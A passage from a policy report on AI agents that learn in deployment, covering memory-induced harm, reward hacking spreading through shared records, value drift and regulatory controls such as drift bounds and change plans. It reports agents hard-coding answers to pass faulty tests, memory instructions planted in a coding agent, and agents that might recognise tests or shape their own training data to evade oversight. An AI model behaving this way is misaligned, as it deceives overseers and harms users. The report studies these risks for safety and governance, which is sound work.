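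Memory can also lead an agent to repeat actions that earned good ratings in situations where they do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each pairing a record of past actions and their ratings with a new request. In a medical case, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing had earned good ratings, and the agent gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Across seven leading models of the time, 71.8% of the responses harmed the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the agents had no memory. Instructing the agents to treat memories as references reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the figures show how strongly a misleading record can affect an agent but give little evidence of how often an agent would build up such a record.

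In a separate simulation, an agent built its own text memory while handling customer service for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Ten requests is a very small test, but this explanation for the decline is plausible. When Shao and colleagues retrained a model's weights on tasks the model had set itself, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A single memorable success can change an agent with a text memory much faster, so last week's test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves today.

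Saved tools also led to unsafe behavior. In 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could save the tool it wrote. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to place files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these, the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Some of these failures come from careless programming, and an agent that wrote a new tool every time might make the same mistakes, but a flaw in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it.

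Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of the six models refused only 7.3% of the time, though this rose to 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for danger first. An attacker who gets a harmful entry into an agent's memory can also affect its behaviour long after the attack.

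### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's behaviour can affect others without any of them being retrained. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

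Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without an example to copy when one sentence told them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

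Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record, 59 also cheated. Agents copied identical code more often when it was marked as accepted, so the label seems to work partly as permission. But agents can still learn a working method from the record when it is marked as rejected.

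A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabeled, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted. Cheating also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

All the models had fixed weights, and most of these results involve shared context rather than lasting change. Vaid tested how far the effect carried over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it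 hadn't. With 168 agents in each group, this difference could easily be chance. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater had led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

This is reassuring about short notes, but the shared record was a file that a company could keep for years. Every new agent that read it would see the accepted cheat, so the shared context would act as lasting memory. Shao and colleagues' agents kept strategies, tools and programs for later tasks, so their results are closer to lasting change. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a permanent memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

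### Could learning in use change an agent's values?

These experiments measured agents' behavior. Some AI safety researchers also worry that learning in deployment could change an agent's values, meaning the goals it pursues across many situations.

Before release, developers choose what a model learns from, so they can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. An agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards, and many jobs reward bad habits. People who are paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and an agent that earns good ratings for closing sales could become more manipulative. How far such an agent might drift depends on how much its updates can change.

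An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. An agent working on an open-ended problem asks whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and the same habit could lead it to question its main goals. It might replace a collection of ordinary values with one simple principle, as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. A chatbot without memory loses its conclusions when the chat ends, but an agent with memory can save them and build on them later. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers can train models not to question their instructions.

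Shared memory could then spread a change from one agent to others. A wish to influence the future would be more likely to spread this way, because an agent that had it would have a reason to write notes that pass it on. Some chatbot personas are a weak precedent. They spread when chatbots persuaded users to paste certain prompts into new chats, so they depended on people to copy the text.

There is little direct evidence that deployed agents' values have changed in any of these ways. The agents in Shao and colleagues' 40 cases did nothing unsafe without their memories, which suggests that the harmful behaviour came from the stored text and that the models' basic tendencies had not changed. Changes to the weights would be harder to remove than stored text.

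A related argument is that safety training loses the advantage of coming last when an agent learns in use, because later changes can overwrite it. Learning in use also weakens measures that developers take earlier, such as leaving material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data. The agent could acquire the same knowledge from its users, and a malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless.

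Freezing the weights only partly preserves the last-mover advantage. Safety training is still the last change to the model, but the agent reads its memories later, just before it acts. This is how the coding agent could refuse less often even though its safety training was untouched.

Learning could also make agents safer. If an agent misbehaves in a situation that nobody anticipated, its developer could teach it to do better within hours. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them more fully. But a method that teaches new skills well won't necessarily teach good conduct equally well.

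### Updates that people can read

All these risks are smaller if updates are bounded and legible. An update is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what changed. A short text file of notes is both, but if the weights can change without restriction, the model can keep drifting, and people can learn very little from a list of altered numbers. Both properties are matters of degree, and an update can have one without the other. Strictly limited weight changes are bounded but hard to interpret, while an agent that freely rewrites its own code makes legible changes with no obvious limit.

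What an agent learns is easier to check and correct when it is stored as text. If an agent's notes contain a false rule about refunds, someone can find it, delete it and test the agent again. If the damage is worse, the developer can delete all the notes and return to the tested version. A monitor can also check the notes for signs of changed goals before the agent acts on them.

But people can read a change without seeing its consequences. The program that answered three times and combined the results was easy to read and looked harmless. A reviewer who read the coding agent's strategies for fixing bugs might well have found nothing to object to either. The volume of text is another problem. An agent that saves 50 notes a day writes more than 18,000 a year, and at a minute each, a person would need about 300 hours to read them. Other models could do most of the reading, but they might miss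 the same things that people do.

Bounded updates are easier to reverse, but they can still have large effects. The coding agent's memory had to fit in its context and was easy to remove, yet with that memory the agent refused barely half of the harmful requests.

Storing what an agent learns as text may be riskier in one respect than storing it in weights. If everything the agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could copy them and start another agent with the same habits, without access to the weights. Opaque shared memories are probably more dangerous, because a harmful habit might pass between agents without anyone noticing.

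The main practical objection to relying on legible memory is that it may not be good enough. Models are still poor at using many connected ideas from their context at once, and difficult scientific research may require the deeper learning that comes from changing weights. If so, companies that store memory only as text could fall behind those that don't. They might then use less legible memory only internally and sell fixed snapshots of the results, though competition from open models that learn without such limits could push them to release it.

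## How could agents that learn in deployment be governed?

Developers of the most capable AI models already have to reassess a model after some changes. The rules suit models that change in distinct steps, and it is often unclear how they apply to an agent that learns a little every day. Researchers have proposed limits on how far a system may drift, logs of what it learns, and other controls, but none is ready for general use. A developer could still adapt the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. Such a plan would give weaker protection with a general-purpose agent than with a heart monitor, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

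### When does a changed model count as new?

Besides its rules for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and agents. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as development of the same model, even after release. A model that had learned from its users for two years would still count as the model the provider first put on sale. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk, but it never has to treat the model as new.

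A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. It normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a customer retrains all its weights every week on another 100 million. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so the customer would reach the threshold after 50,000 weeks, or about 960 years. Guo and colleagues found that far less training can weaken a model's safety. Saved notes involve no training, so they never count towards the threshold.

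The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that it may change its approach. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and would enforce the rules with fines from August 2, 2026.

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapter on safety, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code must submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Such reasons include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, additional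 tools or more computing power during use, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

Tools therefore count. Memory isn't among the examples, but they are only examples, and notes can change what an agent tends to do, as they did in Shao and colleagues' experiments. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cisco in which malicious instructions in Claude Code's memory file altered the agent's behaviour across sessions and projects. It is less clear how far a developer must answer for notes that build up on a customer's computer. The chapter covers models, not whole systems, though developers must consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

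Timing is a bigger problem. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before users get the change. For other changes, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. A model that learns by itself fits neither case well, because the developer chose the learning process but not any particular result. If every weekly update counted as a deliberate change that required an updated report, the developer couldn't release updates weekly, because the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

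A company might respond by keeping each update too small to be material. The Code partly prevents this because the test is whether the explanation in the last report still holds, so small changes count together. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or is similarly safe to a reference model. That reference model must have had a full assessment or been on sale before the Code appeared, so a company can't meet the requirement by comparing each version only with last week's.

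California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" model no later than its release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. According to the National Law Review, these duties are already in effect.

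The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides what counts. One company could therefore count new tools or saved notes while another doesn't, and the two could treat the same weekly update differently. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a precise definition restricts a company more than a vague one. Anthropic has used the same phrase in its own proposal for transparency rules, under which developers would update a model's documentation after a substantial modification.

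The law also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. One could argue that a model that changes while customers are using it is not being deployed again, so the change doesn't trigger the duty to publish a new report. A court might well reject that argument, but legislators could easily remove the doubt.

### How many models, and how often do they change?

In a 2025 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan asks how many learning models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. The answers largely determine which controls are practical. In one scenario, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute. In another, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives.

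The safety check in SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' method, took about five minutes on a small model. If each of the 500 companies ran a similar check after every update, 2,500 machines would be enough. That is affordable, but each model would have changed five more times before its result arrived. If three billion assistants updated once a day, the checks would occupy more than ten million machines around the clock and would test each assistant on only 200 harmful prompts.

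A regulator could reasonably require a thorough test of every version if a few companies each updated one shared model every month. With billions of diverging assistants, it could realistically examine only the model they all start from, how they learn, and a sample of the resulting assistants. Small updates make each version less likely to be dangerous, but testers need many prompts to detect the change.

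### Four proposals

In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that introduced CodeBot, Barez suggests four responses: drift bounds, update logs, separation of stable parts from learning parts, and continuous certification. Barez describes none of them as fully developed.

A drift bound would keep a deployed model within a set distance of the version that passed its tests, and would trigger a new evaluation if the model went further. Choosing what to measure is hard. Weights are easy to compare, but the size of a change in them doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Behaviour is a better measure, although averages hide rare cases. If CodeBot's answers changed completely for one request in 10,000, 99.99% of its answers would be the same, even if all the changed ones were about malware. A useful bound would therefore need separate limits for refusals, security and other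 important behaviour.

Barez also suggests monitoring the model's internal workings. If researchers knew which 50 features made it refuse harmful requests, software could check after every update that they were intact. This would take less work than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe fixed models, and the features could remain intact while the model learned to bypass them.

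Some AI safety researchers suggest running the tested version of a model alongside the version that keeps learning. Software would compare the probabilities that the two assign to each token, and the tested version would take over once the total difference passed a limit. This would encourage the learning version to differ only where its new knowledge mattered most. But running two models is expensive, and a harmful command can be only a few tokens long, so it could stay under the limit.

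Update logs would record what a system learned, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour had changed. Text notes are simple to log. For weights, a list of training examples isn't enough, because harmless-looking examples can erode safety. The developer also has to save the weights themselves. Weekly copies of a shared one-terabyte model would take up 52 terabytes a year, which a large company can easily store. If a million users each had 100 megabytes of their own weights, weekly copies would take up 5,200 terabytes a year, and the logs would also contain a lot of private data.

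Incident reporting rules already depend on such records. Under the EU Code, developers must identify the model involved in a serious incident and analyse the outputs that led to it. The Code warns that the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident. A learning system overwrites part of that information each time it updates, unless the developer keeps the old version.

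One proposal is to divide the system into a part that learns and a part that use can't change, and to keep safety behaviour in the fixed part. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of beliefs", in which people are less willing to revise central beliefs, such as the rules of logic, than beliefs at the edge, which experience often changes. Neural networks may already work a little like this, since some research finds that fine-tuning adds shallow "wrappers" around existing circuits. But nobody knows how to store all of a model's safety behaviour in one place, and other research suggests that a skill is hard to isolate from the broad abilities it depends on.

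Developers can already lock whole components of a system while others learn. They can freeze a model's weights and let it learn only through notes, or put a locked safety classifier between a learning model and its users. Shao and colleagues found that freezing the weights does not by itself preserve refusals. A locked classifier would still block a request for malware after the agent had stopped refusing it. It would be less useful against harm that depends on context, and training could teach the agent to avoid whatever the classifier recognises, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to get around their filter.

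Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. This would require far more staff and access than they have now, and could expose users' conversations to the government. Thorough evaluations are also too slow to run continuously. A model that updates weekly would change four times during an evaluation of 20 business days. A more practical version would combine automatic checks of every update with occasional thorough evaluations of a frozen copy. The EU Code provides a basis for this by requiring developers to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute or access to the model.

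Chan suggests two checks that might still work on a changing model. One is a classifier that takes little compute and reads the model's internal activity while people use it. The other, metamorphic testing, checks that answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An insurer could likewise submit to its model two claim letters that differ only in the customer's name. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, only that both letters should get the same one. Chan notes that developers haven't yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods are unlikely to be sufficient.

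Regulators could also test how a system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting agents through long series of simulated sessions and training other models to predict how the agents will change. Regulators might find, for example, that an agent reliably becomes less cautious after a month of impatient users. But if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, regulators would learn little from a few simulated months about what happens to a million real copies.

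*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Several would limit the damage if an agent learned something harmful, though none is named after learning. They include least privilege, which restricts an agent's access to what its task requires, auditability, interruptibility and legibility. The report also describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. With a learning agent, the developer may control the weights while a customer controls the notes, so somebody has to be responsible for testing the two together.

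### An example of a change plan

A developer could combine these ideas in a plan modelled on the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The plan below is an illustration that no company or regulator has adopted, and its numbers are not recommendations.

Suppose CodeBot writes notes about each customer's project every day, and its maker updates the weights once a week. All customers share one set of weights, but each project has its own notes.

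| | Daily notes | Weekly weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Up to 20 short text notes about the project, such as its naming conventions | Training on the suggestions that consenting users accepted or rejected |
| Changes that need a new evaluation | Sharing notes between customers, or storing them in a form people can't read | New tools, new intended uses, or a different reward |
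| Test before use | A locked model rejects notes about permissions, ratings or when to refuse | 5,000 fresh harmful prompts, and tests of code security, needless refusals and usefulness |
| Limit | 300 notes per project | Compliance with harmful requests below 3%, and other scores within fixed margins of the original's |
| Log | The text, date and source of each note | The weights, training data and test results |
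| Triggers for a pause | Lower refusal rates in a weekly sample of projects | Two failed updates in a row, a serious incident, or a sharp rise in blocked answers |
| Rollback | Restore the notes from an earlier day | Return to the previous version or the original |

Screening notes is meant to prevent refusal erosion. The locked model would accept a note that the project's tests take ten minutes to run, but reject one saying that this user does authorised security work and doesn't need to be questioned. It would reject the second note even if it were true, because a user could plant it. CodeBot could still help the user, but it would have to judge each request separately.

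For the weights, suppose the original version complies with 2% of harmful requests. The plan allows at most a 5% chance each year of releasing any version whose true rate is 3% or more. The maker divides this 5% equally among 52 updates, so each update is allowed about a 0.1% chance of passing in error. To pass, an update's measured rate plus 3.1 standard errors must be below 3%.

In one week, the new version complies with 110 of the 5,000 harmful prompts, or 2.2%. Its upper estimate is about 2.8%, which is below the 3% limit, so it passes. The next week's version complies with 130, or 2.6%. Its upper estimate is 3.3%, so the maker discards it, although its true rate may well be acceptable. A version exactly as safe as the original would pass about 95% of the time. Because the limit stays at 3%, many updates together can't add more than one percentage point to the original's rate unless a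 bad version passes by luck.

The maker also has to test the weights and notes together, because new weights might rely more heavily on notes that were harmless before. Each week it loads the candidate version with notes from 200 randomly chosen projects and repeats some of the tests. It runs them on copies that can't learn, so the tests never become training data.

An update that passes goes first to a small share of users. A random 1% of users stay on the original weights for six months, which lets the maker measure the combined effect of about 26 updates. After the six months, outside testers examine a frozen copy of the updated model for at least 20 business days. If the copy fails, the maker returns everyone to the original weights.

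Rolling back the weights may not undo all the damage. A bad version that was in use for five days would also have left five days of notes, which the restored version would read. The plan therefore has to remove or recheck those notes. The maker should also practise a rollback from time to time, to find out before an emergency whether old versions still work with the current software.

Such a plan could fit within existing rules. Developers that sign the EU Code must report to the AI Office how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and what would invalidate their case for its safety. Under California's SB 53, a large developer could define any change outside its plan as a substantial modification, and would then have to follow that definition. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an official to approve the plan first, as the FDA does. SB 53 also deals mainly with catastrophic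 risks, so it might not cover a plan's limits on insecure code or needless refusals.

### Where the medical analogy weakens

The FDA can require that a plan keep a device's intended use the same, but that requirement would rule out very little for a general-purpose agent, because its intended use is so broad. An intensive-care alarm has one job, which its maker can test, and the maker must make a new submission to advertise it for another. CodeBot is supposed to write code, but users might ask it to run a company's servers or explain a medical database, without any change to the product or its label. Improvements can also be hard to distinguish from new uses, since an agent that gets better at finding bugs may get better at breaking into computers.

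Right answers are also scarcer for agents than in medicine. Doctors can usually agree afterwards whether a patient was unstable. Software can check whether code runs, but it is harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether the agent should have questioned the request. Metamorphic tests avoid part of this problem by checking for consistency, but an agent can be consistently wrong. A plan based on the available answers may therefore miss what is hard to score, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery in GPT-4o.

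A medical device maker can send the same new version to every hospital. The FDA treats local versions of a device as a special case, but they are normal for agents with memory. Suppose CodeBot works on 100,000 projects and the notes in 500 of them have badly weakened its refusals. A random sample of 200 projects has a 63% chance of including at least one of the 500. If only 100 projects are affected, the chance falls to 18%. The maker could test more projects, but it would need permission to copy private notes into its tests.

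The most serious difference is that an agent can influence, through its own choices, what it later learns from. Medical software can also change its own training data, as when an alarm saves patients and makes their condition look less dangerous, but the alarm can't choose which patients to save. An agent writes its own notes, decides when to ask a question, and can persuade the person who rates it. It can learn to use this influence without any intention to deceive. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits because of how its reward worked, and an agent that writes both code and the tests for it could similarly learn to write easy tests.

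An agent that understood how its maker trained it could deliberately produce data that would preserve its current habits. It might also recognise the 5,000 prompts as a test and behave well only while answering them, in which case the plan's statistics would correctly describe its behaviour on the test but not in use. This is already a practical concern, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's report describes models' ability to undermine control as a major challenge for safety testing. An alarm for heart patients doesn't pose this problem, because it can't tell whether its readings come from a hospital or a test file and has no goals that would be served by telling them apart.

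These differences weaken the plan's guarantees more than they reduce the usefulness of its procedures. Fixed pass marks, comparisons with the original, numbered versions and a tested way to restore an earlier version would be useful for any agent. But a medical regulator can often conclude that a device that passes will work about as well as before, whereas passing shows only that CodeBot has not become much worse in the ways somebody thought to test.

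### What strict rules could make worse

Learning can also correct faults, so delaying updates leaves those faults in place for longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that developers turn agents' successes and failures into reusable lessons, then check that the agents improve on similar tasks. If a correction were held for a week until the next update, a widely used assistant could repeat the same mistake many thousands of times in the meantime. If the mistake were a security hole, attackers could exploit it.

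A plan could allow a faster process for urgent corrections that only restrict the agent, such as a rule that blocks a function with a known flaw. These corrections would still need a quick test, because a badly written rule can also block useful work. But a developer can check a narrow restriction much more quickly than a change to every weight.

Strict rules might also push learning into forms that are harder to see. If regulators counted only weight updates, companies would have a reason to store more of what an agent learns in its memory. That would be an improvement if the memory were readable text, but it would make oversight harder if companies used unreadable memories such as Cartridges. The Commission's compute threshold has this weakness, because an agent can learn a great deal after release without much training. A rule would be harder to avoid if it covered any lasting change in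 behaviour, wherever the system stores it.

Companies might keep their learning agents for internal use. SB 53 partly covers this, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. Customers who add their own memory to a downloaded model would be harder to control, because its developer may never know. No government has yet imposed strict rules on learning agents, so how much either would happen is a guess.

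Lighter rules for updates that people can read, limit and reverse could reduce the incentive. In the plan for CodeBot, notes can take effect the same day, while changes to the weights must wait for the weekly test. If companies build their tools around readable notes, they will also have more to lose by switching to memories that nobody can inspect. Some AI safety researchers want to encourage this by improving text-based methods, for example by having a second model turn rated examples into better written instructions. They acknowledge that such methods may achieve less than changing the weights, and that making learning safer could speed up the development of more dangerous agents.
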